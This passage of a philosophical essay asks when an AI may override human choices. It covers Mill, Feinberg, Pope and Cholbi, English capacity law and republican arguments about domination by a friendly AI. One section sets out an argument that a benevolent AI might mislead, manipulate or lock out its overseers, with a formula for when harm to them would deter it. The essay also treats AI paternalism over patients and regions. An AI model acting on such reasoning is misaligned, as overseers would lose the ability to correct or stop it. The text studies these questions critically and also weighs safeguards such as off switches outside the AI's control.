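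Mill defended the principle by its benefits, not as an abstract right. His strongest argument was that when the public interferes in private conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly, because most people judge others by their own tastes. This argument gets weaker as the guardian gets better informed. Mill also thought that when a danger is uncertain, only the person running the risk can judge whether the motive is good enough. Better information weakens this argument less, because an AI may know the precise odds of dying on a mountain without knowing what the climb is worth to the climber.

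Mill did not apply the principle to peoples he called "barbarians", just as he excluded them from his rule against intervention. Three other exceptions in *On Liberty* bear more directly on the patient:

- If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. He wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If the bridge is merely risky, others may only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.
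- Children need protection from their own actions. The principle covers only adults, and Mill left it to the law to fix the age at which adulthood begins.
- Nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery. Others normally respect a choice because it is evidence of what the chooser wants, and someone who stays in a situation voluntarily keeps supplying that evidence. A slave can't leave, so staying shows nothing, and the sale gives up the very freedom that was the reason for respecting it.

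The slavery exception doesn't justify treating the patient by force, even though death also ends a person's freedom. A slave goes on living under someone else's control, perhaps regretting the sale every day, but death doesn't leave the patient trapped in that way. If ending one's own future choices were enough to justify force, the AI could also ban mountaineering because climbers risk death.

### Whether the choice is voluntary

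Mill's bridge is the model for soft paternalism, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out in *Harm to Self* (1986). He holds that others may prevent a dangerous choice only if it isn't substantially voluntary, though they may stop someone briefly to find out whether it is. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he thinks preventing self-harm that isn't substantially voluntary is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition.

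Feinberg's test is whether a choice is voluntary, not whether it is wise. Suppose three patients refuse the same life-saving drug. The first wrongly believes that it causes blindness. The second would rather have six good months at home than years of treatment. The third wants to live to old age but doesn't want to miss the football season. Under Feinberg's test, the AI may stop the first patient until somebody has corrected the mistake, but it must let the other two refuse, even though most people would think the third patient's choice foolish.

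Feinberg later softened his opposition to hard paternalism, which overrides even informed and voluntary choices. Pope (2002) reports in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg conceded in 1988 that a person's own good always counts for something against their freedom, though rarely enough to outweigh it. In *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, Pope (2005) also accuses Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover laws that override voluntary choices. This matters for an AI because hardly anyone decides with full information and a calm mind. If every lapse in information or calm makes a choice involuntary, a soft paternalist can override as much as a hard one while claiming to respect people's choices.

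### The capacity test in English law

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, limits this kind of stretching. It requires doctors and courts to presume that a person has capacity until someone shows otherwise. They must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things:

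- understand the relevant information, including the likely results of deciding either way;
- retain it for long enough to decide;
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
- communicate the decision by any means, such as speech, sign language or blinking.

The test of mental capacity applies to one decision at one time. Someone with dementia may be able to refuse an injection in the morning but unable to sell a house that afternoon. A diagnosis doesn't settle whether someone has capacity. In an English case from 1993, a man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot, although they thought he would probably die without the operation. The judge found that he understood the choice well enough to make it, and he survived without the amputation.

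Weighing is the hardest of the four abilities to judge. A patient with severe anorexia may recite the risks of starvation and still be unable to weigh them against the fear of gaining a pound. But a patient who gives survival little weight for a considered reason may sound the same in a short interview. A doctor who can't imagine refusing the treatment may easily mistake disagreement for an inability to weigh.

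The Act covers less than soft paternalism does. A healthy patient who refuses treatment because a website misled them, or because their brother is threatening them, has no impairment of mind or brain. They therefore have capacity under the Act, although their refusal is hardly voluntary. English courts deal with such cases under separate rules about misinformation and undue influence. An AI that checked only for capacity would miss these cases.

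### Hard paternalism with conditions

The football fan passes all these tests and dies for the sake of a few matches. Conly would save him because he gains more from being forced than he loses. Pope would also allow hard paternalism, but only if it meets seven conditions.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| There is strong evidence that the other six conditions hold | Doubtful cases, and prejudice posing as protection, such as keeping women out of the law because of their "delicacy" |
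| The aim is to protect the person from significant harm | Compulsory push-ups, which confer a benefit, and bans on tongue-splitting, which does only minor harm |
| The person has little at stake in the choice, or has a lot at stake for irrational reasons | Bans on mountaineering, and transfusions for adults whose faith forbids them |
| No morally preferable, less restrictive alternative is available | Force where a label, an incentive or safety equipment would work |
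| The interference will very probably succeed | A treatment with little chance of working |
| The harm prevented outweighs the harm caused | A rescue that does more damage than the danger |
| The interference is no more restrictive than necessary | Taking over all of someone's medical care to give one injection |

Pope's standard example is the seat belt. Not wearing one can kill, and few people consider going without one central to their lives. He would also ban cigarettes, and he would stop a friend from spending his family's life savings on a gimmick from a television advertisement. The football fan who refuses treatment may qualify too, if he cares much more about growing old than about this season. But forcing treatment on him may fail the sixth condition if it means months of restraint in a hospital bed, even though his reason for refusing is trivial.

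The third condition is the weakest part of the scheme. Pope wants to protect a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood but not a man who cuts off his hand and plucks out his eye because he thinks God requires it. Both men have a great deal at stake, but Pope says that the Witness's belief has a long-established scriptural basis, while the other man is taking an obvious exaggeration in the Gospels literally. This distinction requires the AI to judge biblical interpretation, and it favours old religions over new ones, since every established faith began with a few people whom their neighbours thought mad. Pope reduces this problem by telling the guardian to defer unless there is no room for reasonable dispute, as a judge defers to a jury.

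Pope's treatment of death also contains a tension. He says that when a basic interest such as survival conflicts with the projects a person cares about most, the projects take priority and losing the basic interest is not a significant harm. Yet he later lists the Witness's refusal of a transfusion as a case of high harm. Neither view would allow forcing the transfusion on the Witness. But the difference matters for someone whose deepest commitment strikes the guardian as irrational, because only the second view counts their death as a harm that could justify force.

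### Ends and means

A rule could instead permit hard paternalism whenever it benefits the person enough. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, thinks a single threshold is too simple, because two acts that bring the same benefit may interfere with a person's reasoning in very different ways. He compares two people who want to make a friend more frugal. One tells the friend not to give her birthday presents, and the other disables the pop-up advertisements that tempt the friend to spend. Cholbi considers the second act more objectionable.

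Cholbi divides rational agency into the powers of recognition, discrimination and satisfaction. Interfering with a power is worse the more central that power is to a person's identity. This helps explain why replacing a person's ends is generally worse than correcting their choice of means. For example, two patients might refuse a treatment that could add twenty years to each of their lives. If one wants to live but is afraid of needles, an AI that overrides the fear still serves that patient's own goal. If the other thinks the extra years are not worth having, an AI that overrides the refusal must substitute a goal of its own.

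In the formula, *A*, the damage to self-government, therefore varies with the kind of interference. Suppose the treatment averts 100 units of harm and a false alarm causes 10. If *A* is 20 for correcting means, the AI needs to be 27% sure that refusal will lead to the harm. If *A* is 90 for replacing ends, it needs to be 91% sure. Even the higher threshold doesn't protect the second patient from being overridden, because death is almost certain without treatment. Cholbi accepts such results in principle, since he regards paternalism as a powerful but not always decisive objection to an act.

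Means and ends can be hard to tell apart. A believer may refuse a blood transfusion as a means to salvation, and an AI that thinks the religion is false could say it is only correcting an error about means. By that reasoning, it could correct almost any commitment by finding a more general goal behind it. To avoid this, the AI would have to treat a commitment as an end whenever the person has organised their life around it, even if it could also be described as a means to something else.

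Cholbi also argues that people owe each other deference even when they reason imperfectly. This matters more for an AI than for a doctor. Paternalists have to believe that they judge better than the person they override, and this belief is often just conceit in people but may be true for an AI. On Cholbi's account, the AI's interference would still wrong the person to some extent, because it replaces their judgement with its own.

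### Whether riskier choices need more capacity

Feinberg thought the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more voluntary it should have to be. Many doctors apply a similar sliding scale to capacity, so a slightly confused patient may refuse a vitamin pill but not an emergency operation. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defend such a scale in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They think a standard of capacity has to balance protecting people with letting them decide, and that the right balance depends on how harmful a mistake would be. One fixed standard would be too strict for minor choices or too lax for dangerous ones.

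Critics reply that danger doesn't make a decision harder to understand. Choosing between an injection and certain death is simpler than choosing a pension, so it may require less ability. A sliding scale also allows a patient to be capable of accepting a treatment but incapable of refusing it, so the doctor asks for a decision but is ready to honour only one answer. Somebody also has to decide which choices are dangerous enough to need a higher standard. If the AI does this by its own values, it can find people incapable because it disagrees with them.

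A more modest version of the sliding scale requires more evidence of a patient's ability to decide when the stakes are higher, but does not require greater ability. Pope cites several writers who make this distinction. A doctor might accept a nod from a patient refusing a vitamin pill, but arrange a second interview and another opinion before accepting a refusal that will be fatal. This version keeps most of the sliding scale's appeal without telling patients who understand their choice that the stakes are too high for them to make it.

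Pope treats the demand for more evidence of capacity as parallel to his own demand for strong evidence before anyone interferes, but the two have opposite effects when doubt remains. The AI overrides in doubtful cases if the patient must prove capacity, whereas it abstains if it must prove that an override is justified. A fair compromise is to let the AI delay an irreversible choice for a short, fixed time while it looks for better evidence, and then let the choice stand if the doubt remains. If a patient will bleed to death within the hour, there may be no time for this, and whether they live then depends on who has the burden of proof.

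### Agreeing in advance to an override

Some people ask others to overrule them later. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask an AI to freeze her savings if she starts sleeping two hours a night and planning extravagant purchases. Cholbi holds that interference isn't paternalistic if the person consents to it. On this view, the AI would be carrying out her earlier judgement, even if she objected at the time.

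An AI following a person's earlier instructions to stop her is easiest to accept when she has since lost capacity. Soft paternalism would allow the AI to protect her even without the instructions, which specify how to do it. The case is harder when she still has capacity and has changed her mind. Perhaps she has worked out what buying a horse would cost and really wants one. English law would favour her later decision, since a capable adult can refuse treatment they agreed to earlier. Dutch mental-health law gives more weight to the earlier decision, by letting patients write directives that can authorise compulsory care during a later crisis.

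People can also bind others in advance not to save them. Pope describes Maria Duran, a Jehovah's Witness who needed a liver transplant. She signed a document that refused blood "no matter what my medical condition" and declared her relatives' disagreement irrelevant. A Pennsylvania court ruled in 2001 that nobody could override it. An AI that honoured instructions to save people but ignored instructions to let them die would be using consent as an excuse for what it would have done anyway.

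Mill's slavery exception suggests a limit on what a person can authorise. Someone who permanently authorises an AI to override any decision it dislikes gives up the freedom to change their mind, much as someone who sells themselves into slavery does. A person gives up far less with an instruction that covers one kind of danger for one year. The instruction could also let them cancel it at any time, with the cancellation taking effect after three days. Many impulses would pass in that time, and a woman who has calmly decided to buy a racehorse could still buy one afterwards.

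### The refusal under each test

The table applies these tests to the patient's refusal and to several variations on it. In each case, treatment would very probably save the patient's life.

| The patient | Mill | Soft paternalism | English law | Pope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a settled view of what life is worth having | Let the refusal stand | Let it stand | Let it stand | Let it stand |
| Refuses for a trivial reason | Let it stand | Let it stand | Let it stand | May override if the other conditions hold |
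| Is depressed | Depends on whether the patient can reflect | Depends on whether the refusal is voluntary | Depends on whether the patient can weigh the information | The same, but may override a voluntary refusal that means little to the patient |
| Is misinformed | Warn; restrain only if there is no time | Correct the mistake first | Inform; the refusal may be invalid | Inform first |
| Is seventeen | Protect, if the law sets adulthood at eighteen | Depends on maturity | A court may override | Presume that the patient can't yet decide |
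| Has a settled religious belief | Let it stand | Let it stand | Let it stand | Let it stand, unless the belief is plainly irrational |

A depressed patient may still have the capacity to refuse treatment. Their reasons may long predate the illness, which the AI can check by reading old letters or asking their friends. It should worry more if the patient used to want treatment and now says they don't deserve it. If there is time, the AI can offer treatment for the depression and ask again. English law sometimes allows compulsory treatment of a mental disorder even when the patient has capacity, but that power doesn't cover an unrelated cancer.

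A misinformed patient usually needs only a conversation, but it is harder to help a patient who hears the facts and doesn't believe them. Someone who distrusts doctors because one once lied to them is reasoning from experience, even if this doctor is honest, unlike someone who believes that the nurses are replacing their blood with paint. Many patients fall between these two because they have read something false and trust the person who wrote it. A second adviser they choose themselves will often help them more than force.

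English courts can authorise life-saving treatment for a seventeen-year-old against their will, even if the patient understands the choice better than many adults do. An age limit is a crude measure of maturity, but everyone knows it in advance, and no official has to judge which teenagers seem wise. This protection also ends at eighteen, so the AI has little reason to force treatment that can safely wait two months until the patient's birthday. If treatment can't wait, a single operation is easier to justify than a course of treatment that the patient could lawfully abandon at eighteen.

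When a patient refuses blood on religious grounds, the AI should look for coercion, not errors in theology. A believer who has refused blood for twenty years, including when alone with a doctor, is making a voluntary choice, but the choice may not be voluntary if the patient refuses only while an elder is in the room. Asking everyone else to leave is an easy way to check.

### A guardian that reads capacity better than a doctor

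In an invented example, 1,000 patients refuse life-saving treatment and 100 of them lack capacity. A doctor spots 80 of the 100 but also wrongly judges that 90 of the other 900 lack capacity. The doctor overrides 170 refusals, and more than half of the overrides are mistakes. An AI that spots 99 and misjudges only nine overrides 108 refusals. It saves 19 more patients who lack capacity and wrongly overrides 81 fewer who have it. If an AI could do this, it would be hard to justify keeping the doctor's test.

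Better readings would also remove some excuses for interfering. *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012) defines hard paternalism as interfering with a choice known to be voluntary enough to be the person's own. A stranger who doesn't know whether the man on the bridge has seen the broken planks can justify grabbing him to find out, but an AI that already knows he has seen them can't. The AI would also have less need to demand extra evidence that a dangerous choice is voluntary, or to use age as a stand-in for maturity.

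But even if the AI measures capacity accurately, people still have to decide how much to require. Understanding and the ability to weigh information come in degrees, so if the AI scored them from 0 to 100, people would have to choose whether a patient needs 50 or 80 to refuse treatment. Raising the threshold might add 300 overrides to the 108, even if the AI measured every patient correctly. A very sensitive test would also detect some fear, fatigue or wishful thinking in almost everyone, so an AI that wanted to intervene would always have a reason. People therefore need to set the threshold before the AI starts measuring, and it should not be changed because the AI dislikes someone's decision.

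The least controversial use of this skill is to help people decide for themselves. The AI might notice that a patient thinks clearly at nine in the morning but not after the afternoon painkillers, and ask the doctor to come at nine. It could also notice that the patient has misunderstood one word in the consent form. The Act already requires such help where practicable, and an AI would make much more of it practicable.

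### How "Positive Alignment" frames the question

Researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere argue in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., May 2026) that developers should build AI that actively helps people to flourish, as well as preventing harm. They acknowledge that this invites paternalism, and ask when an AI may "constrain, redirect or resist" what a user wants now for the sake of the user's longer-term good. They don't propose a threshold. They say the question has no purely technical answer, and leave open who should define flourishing.

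Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from what they call technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets the goals for them. They compare the AI to a lawyer or doctor who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to the client. They also suggest training models to resist, when needed, short-term preferences that conflict with users' stated long-term goals.

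A stated goal is weaker grounds for an override than advance consent. Suppose the patient once told the AI that she hoped to see her daughter graduate. If she later refuses treatment, the AI may remind her of this and ask whether it still matters to her, but sharing that hope did not amount to agreeing to be held down. Resisting her preference could mean anything from asking a question to locking a door, so the distinction between guidance and imposition is useful only if her consent covers the specific action the AI takes.

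Laukkonen and colleagues would let communities as well as individuals decide what their AI systems aim for. That suits a town choosing how its AI should moderate public debates, but it is risky for a patient. The patient's neighbours might choose an AI that forces treatment on everyone, or the patient's church might choose one that withholds treatment even from members who have quietly stopped believing.

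## The objection that the power to override is itself the harm

The thresholds discussed so far specify when an AI may use its power over people. Philosophical republicans, who think that being free means having no master, object to the AI having that power at all. Suppose an AI could undo any vote in the region but has decided to undo only those that lead to massacre. The assembly then makes even its decisions about drains and festivals only with the AI's permission. If the AI raised its threshold and intervened less often, the assembly would still have a master and so would not be free.

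### The slave of a kindly master

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to revive this view, traces it to Rome. In an interview with *Persuasion*, he describes the Romans' image of a slave with a kind, gentle master. The slave may do as he likes from morning to night, but the Romans still called him unfree because he had a master. Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett say the same of nineteenth-century wives in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019). A wife was better off with a kind husband than a cruel one, but the law gave both men wide discretion to use force, so even a kind man's wife could live as she wished only while he stayed kind.

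The opposing view is that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors, including doors you don't want to go through. If only the doors you wanted counted, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even when all the doors are open and you can walk through any of them, the doorkeeper controls where you go. Pettit has also argued that you can't make yourself free by winning the doorkeeper's favor, just as the prisoner can't by wanting less.

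Pettit calls this condition domination. One agent dominates another by having the power to interfere at will in the other's choices, whether or not it uses that power. He is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. Under what he calls the eyeball test, people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

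### Arbitrary and controlled interference

Pettit does not object to interference that the person affected controls. In one of his examples, which Simpson (2017) retells in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet. The friend must return it 24 hours after the man asks for it. Making the man wait is interference, but it is on his terms, so the friend does not dominate him. If the friend keeps the key for a week because the man is still drinking too much, the friend dominates him, even if the motive is kind.

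Pettit called the friend's behaviour in the second case "arbitrary" before he switched to "uncontrolled". The newer word is clearer, because "arbitrary" suggests that the interference is foolish or unfair, and he means only that nothing checks it. Even when an AI correctly foresees a disaster and prevents it, its interference is uncontrolled if the people it overrode had no way to stop the AI.

On this view, the woman who asks an AI to freeze her savings during a manic episode, and who can cancel the instruction with three days' notice, is in the same position as the man with the cabinet. In an ordinary hospital, the patient who refuses treatment is free even though the doctors are strong enough to hold the patient down, because a court would punish them for doing so. If an AI replaced both the doctors and the court, the same refusal would stand only while the AI respected it.

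### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligent machines. He starts from a remark that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if people were lucky, the computers might decide to keep them as pets. Researchers who worry about this usually try to make the machines friendly. Sparrow thinks that would leave people as pets, in five steps:

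1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligent AI would have that power, because it could defeat human attempts to limit it.
3. Making the AI friendly changes what it wants to do, but not what it is able to do.
4. So people who lived with a friendly superintelligence would be unfree, however well it treated them.
5. So anyone who thinks such an AI may be coming has a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

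Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, even if it interfered only in people's interests. He takes more seriously the defence that the AI could consult people first and do only what they had agreed to, because an AI that carries out decisions resembles a government's civil service more than its legislature. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". This requires that those in power justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and that citizens can stop them when the justification fails. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow the AI in step 2.

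Sparrow also expects people to behave like pets. Knowing that the AI might turn against them, they would try to please it, and worrying about its reactions would make it harder for them to plan. He points out that many women and many employees already know what it is like to adapt their lives to someone else's moods.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Sparrow takes from writers on superintelligence. He admits that he struggles to form an opinion on whether such machines will arrive. If people could reliably switch the AI off, the argument would fail at step 2.

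### A cost that no threshold reduces

The threshold formula leaves out the harm that republican political theorists object to most, which is living under the AI's power at all. People suffer this harm whether the AI overrides a decision or lets it stand, so it affects whether an AI should have the power to override but not the threshold for using it.

In an invented example, the region makes ten decisions over ten years that each have a 30% chance of disaster, and two that each have a 90% chance. An override prevents 100 units of harm if disaster was coming, does 10 units of harm if it was not, and does another 20 units of harm to self-government either way. Overriding a decision with a 30% chance of disaster therefore prevents a net 3 units of harm on average, and overriding one with a 90% chance prevents 69. Suppose that living under the AI's power for ten years does 150 units of harm.

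| The AI | Overrides | Gain from overrides | Gain less the cost of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides above 27% | 12 | 168 | 18 |
| Overrides above 80% | 2 | 138 | −12 |
| Could override but never does | 0 | 0 | −150 |
| Has no power to override | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A more restrained AI does worse, because its power harms people just as much but benefits them less. The worst of the four is an AI that keeps its power and promises never to use it. Anyone who thinks *D* is large should therefore be no happier with a reserved domain than with frequent overrides, unless the AI gives up its ability to enter that domain.

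All this assumes that *D* stays the same however rarely the AI acts. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* describes the view of some philosophers who disagree and think people are unfree in proportion to how likely interference is. On this view, an AI that overrides two decisions instead of twelve would take away much less freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, partly agrees. He thinks people under someone's power have two reasons for concern. One is that the power might be used against them, which matters less as the chance of it shrinks. The other is that they are under the power at all, which remains a concern however small that chance is.

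How much remains is hard to say. The most vivid examples of domination involve masters and husbands whose moods matter, which gives the people under them a reason to flatter them. If an AI intervened only to prevent massacres, and neither praise nor insult affected it, people would have no reason to flatter it or keep quiet. They would still be acting with the AI's permission, and Pettit holds that this makes them unfree even if they never learn of it. Some readers will agree, while others will feel that nothing has been lost. The theory explains why *D* might be above zero, but it doesn't provide a value for it.

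### An AI with fixed values

One reply to Sparrow is that an AI whose values are fixed can't interfere at will, because its will never changes. Sparrow thinks an AI that could want to harm people but never will still dominates them, since it could harm them if it wanted to. He concedes that an AI unable to want to harm them would leave them free, but doubts that anybody could build one, or that a machine with such limits would count as an intelligent agent. He also worries that fixing an AI's values would make any mistakes in them permanent.

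His doubt about agency is weak. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, observes that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks they lack agency as a result.

Pettit's own rule is stricter than the reply needs. As Simpson reports it, neither goodwill nor moral conviction protects the weaker party, because the stronger party can act against its convictions. Protection requires either an external check or an internal one that makes the stronger party unable to act, as a phobia of heights can make a man unable to chase you up a ladder even if he badly wants to. Fixed values would have to disable an AI in the same way, and it wouldn't be enough that the AI had never been tempted.

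The reply is also hard to reconcile with a threshold. An AI that is to stop massacres in the region must be able to overpower militias, so the disability has to cover budgets but not militias. If only the AI's own judgement separates the two, it may decide that a budget will starve a district and treat it as a massacre. Physical limits are more convincing because they don't depend on that judgement. An AI that can lock the region's rifles but has no access to the region's accounts can't rewrite the budget.

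Luck would want an AI to be able to act against people's interests in some cases. He imagines that humanity grows decadent and fearful, and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its comforts. An AI with no power to oppose people would have to let them, so Luck prefers one that could stop them. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something may still dominate them for the right reasons. He compares this to intervening when parents mistreat a child. Stopping a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly does more harm than good, but stopping a parent from burning the child with a cigarette does not.

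Luck also points out that Sparrow's reasoning would apply to a perfectly good God, who could interfere whenever he chose and whom nobody could depose. By that reasoning, people who value freedom should hope he doesn't exist. Some republicans may accept that. For those who don't, the example suggests that domination by a good enough agent is worth tolerating, even though it is still a harm. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He and Luck therefore disagree mainly about how large *D* is and how good the AI would be, and Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be good enough.

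### The comparison with states

Sparrow's argument also faces the earlier objection that nobody is fully sovereign now. If a government's power over its citizens is already domination, an AI's power over them would change little.

Pettit answers that a state can have this power without dominating its citizens, if they control how it is used. He names three powers that they must take from it:

- the power to keep people inside its borders, which a constitutional right to leave removes;
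- the power to pick on particular people, which general laws and independent courts restrict;
- the power to choose whatever general laws it likes, which elections, lawsuits and protests restrict.

The controls are good enough when people who lose out can blame "tough luck". If the government builds a prison behind your house, you may be furious, but you should have good reason to think that a fair procedure could have put it there without anybody wishing you ill.

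This answer shows that a power to coerce isn't always domination. It doesn't excuse the AI, because the state's power is acceptable only if its citizens control it, and the AI's subjects have no such control. The comparison is more favorable to the AI where citizens don't control their state either. Somebody living under a dictator would lose little freedom if a benevolent AI replaced the dictator, and would probably live longer.

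The region fails the test as well. Members of the minority can't regard compulsory registration as tough luck, since the assembly targeted them for who they are. The majority dominates them, so on the republican view they have a reason to want a protector. But a protector that nobody controls would also dominate them, even if it was kind. Republicans can accept that such a protector may save the minority's lives and still deny that it makes them free.

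### Groups that could always overpower someone

Simpson argues that Pettit's standard condemns every possible society. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could together. The slave still depends on their goodwill, so by Pettit's reasoning they dominate him. In Simpson's more realistic version, a Dalit man, from the bottom of India's caste system, draws water from a village well. Everyone in the village has come to reject caste, and he no longer thinks about the danger of being attacked. But the villagers could still join together and attack him, and only their moral convictions prevent it.

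Everyone is surrounded by groups like this. Republicans can't deny that such groups have power, because they rely on one of them, the people, to keep the state in check. Simpson argues that if citizens acting together can resist a government, they can also overpower any one citizen.

Pettit replies that an agent that can interfere with you is different from the possibility that such an agent will come to exist. Hostile customers in a café dominate a stranger if each knows that the others would back him up. Until they know this about each other, they may come to dominate the stranger but do not yet. He also thinks the people can check a state without being able to do anything else they like, just as drivers can avoid collisions by following the rules of the road without having a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

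The reply works better for drivers than for villagers. Drivers would have to organise an attack from scratch, but a village that once enforced caste by violence may need little prompting to attack again. Simpson seems right that people depend to some extent on their neighbours' decency, and he concludes that freedom requires civic virtue. A defender of the AI can argue that if decency helps keep people free in any society, the AI's benevolence should also help to some extent.

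The AI's benevolence should count for less than the villagers' decency. A hundred villagers would have to abandon their convictions at about the same time, find each other and accept the risk that some of them would be hurt. One change to the AI would be enough, and it could act the same day. Domination comes in degrees, so the AI can be a much worse case than the village even if Simpson's argument is sound.

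### A power that people can revoke

The best reply is that if people can take the AI's power away, they control it, and by Pettit's own account it doesn't dominate them. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, describes domination as interference at the stronger party's discretion and without accountability, and an AI that people could dismiss would be accountable to them.

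Revoking power is easy when the guardian is weak. A town can replace its lifeguards by not renewing their contracts. Revoking the power of a guardian much stronger than everybody else depends on several conditions that a town can take for granted.

The off switch has to work even when the AI objects. If it works only because the AI allows it, people still depend on the AI's permission. The switch must therefore be outside the AI's control, and people must be able to tell what the AI is doing without relying on its own reports. They also need a shared plan, much as citizens know when and where to vote, because millions of people who would each like to dismiss the AI can't do it unless each knows what to do and expects the others to do it. And they must be able to manage without the AI afterwards, which is another reason to keep paper records and train human engineers.

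An AI that can disarm a country in an hour will have finished before anybody can object, so the power to dismiss it later may be worth little. People could instead require it to get permission before each use of force, and give it no means of acting alone. In the region, that could delay a rescue by hours while the militias are killing people. People could also keep the AI from becoming so much stronger than they are, as Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026. Both approaches reduce *D* by giving up some of what the AI could have done.

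It also matters who can revoke the AI's power to override. If the region's voters can, a majority planning a massacre will dismiss the AI first. If only the minority can, the AI is in effect an armed force under the minority's control. A wider body could decide instead, such as all the regions the AI protects, each with an equal vote. The majority in one region would then have some control over the AI but couldn't remove it alone to carry out a massacre. A province in a federal state is in roughly the same position, and both arrangements fail when most of the other members don't care what happens there.

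Revocation is much simpler for the patient, who only needs to be able to dismiss the AI and be treated by people it doesn't control.

### Why a benevolent AI might disable its overseers

An AI might have reason to weaken these arrangements even if all it wants is for people to do well. Clark (2026) sets out the argument in *The Veto Variable*. People hold a veto over an AI when they can change its goal or shut it down. An AI that is sure of its goal, and expects no useful corrections, will regard every possible veto as a risk to that goal. If the goal is human welfare, killing everyone would remove the risk but also destroy what the AI cares about. But only a small part of humanity holds the veto: the staff of AI companies and their regulators. The AI could mislead them, make itself indispensable to them or lock them out, and the rest of humanity would be as well off as before.

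Clark argues that an AI devoted to welfare might not welcome its overseers' interventions, because overseers also act for reasons that have little to do with anyone's welfare, such as fear of lawsuits, commercial rivalry and political pressure. For example, a company with nervous insurers might switch off an AI that is curing people.

Manipulating the overseers does harm them, and an AI that counts everyone's welfare would count that. Clark asks whether it would count enough. Let *ρ* be the overseers' share of the population, *μ* the fraction of an overseer's welfare that manipulation destroys, and *N* what the AI gains by it, after its other costs, as a fraction of the most its goal could achieve. The harm to the overseers deters the AI only if

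*N* ≤ *μρ*.

Clark supposes that 20,000 of 8.1 billion people are overseers, so *ρ* is about 2.5 in a million. Even if manipulation completely ruined all 20,000 lives, making *μ* equal to 1, the harm would not deter an AI that stood to gain a thousandth of its goal. On Clark's simplifying assumption that the goal's maximum equals the whole population's welfare, that gain is worth the welfare of 8.1 million people. Around 8.1 million people, about 400 times as many, would have to hold the veto before the harm to them matched the gain. In a town where 200 of the 10,000 residents oversee the AI, however, the harm to them can outweigh gains of up to 2%. If the overseers live elsewhere and the AI cares only about the town, it gives no weight to the harm to them.

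Whether the argument holds depends on what the AI thinks welfare is.

| What the AI counts as welfare | What it loses by manipulating overseers | Does this deter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and freedom from suffering | Nothing, if the overseers feel no worse | No |
| A measured score, such as reported satisfaction | Nothing that the score records | No |
| Each person's own unmanipulated judgement, added up | Some of the overseers' welfare | Only if they are a large enough share of the population |
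| People's control over whatever governs them | Some of everybody's welfare | Yes |
| Welfare with extra weight for the worst off | Possibly a great deal, even for one overseer | It can |
| Autonomy as a limit that the AI may not cross | It breaks the limit with the first overseer | Yes |

In premise 2 of the dilemma, a value-aligned AI cares about people's freedom to run their own lives. The table shows that this description isn't precise enough. If the AI cares that each person makes up their own mind, it can add up everyone's freedom and find that deceiving 20,000 officials hardly changes the total. If it cares that people control what governs them, deceiving the officials takes that control from all 8.1 billion people. Clark expects developers to find the second kind harder to train into a system because it is harder to measure.

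Clark acknowledges that the argument has limits. Manipulation may take too much effort or be too likely to fail, in which case the AI has no reason to try it and the comparison doesn't arise. A campaign that had to manipulate the wider public would harm many more people, and the AI would weigh that harm. No one knows whether real systems are as sure of their goals as the argument requires.

Vetoes can also become rare because the overseers have watched the AI closely and found that it deserves their trust. From outside, this can look just like successful manipulation. Clark tells the two apart by asking whether the overseers could still stop the AI and whether their beliefs about it come from what it has done.

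Giving the veto to more people would help, and so would making attempts to influence them easier to detect. The solution that depends least on the number of overseers is an AI that expects to make mistakes and wants someone to catch them. If its overseers prevent errors that would set back its goal more than their needless interventions do, then disabling them would be a mistake by the AI's own standards, however many there are. This reason to keep them would weaken as the AI learned to make fewer mistakes.

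## Whether an AI can tell that people are choosing badly

An AI that stopped making mistakes would lose its best reason to keep its overseers, but it is unclear how close an AI could get to making none. Every threshold for overriding human choices also depends on how rarely the AI is wrong, because it must judge that harm is coming and that an override would help.

The AI can make three kinds of error, and an AI that avoids one may still make the others. It can get the facts wrong, for example by predicting a massacre that would not have happened. It can misread what people value, for example by mistaking a patient's considered refusal for confusion. It can also misjudge the effects of stepping in, and make things worse even when it understands the facts and what people value.

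### Forecasting mass killing

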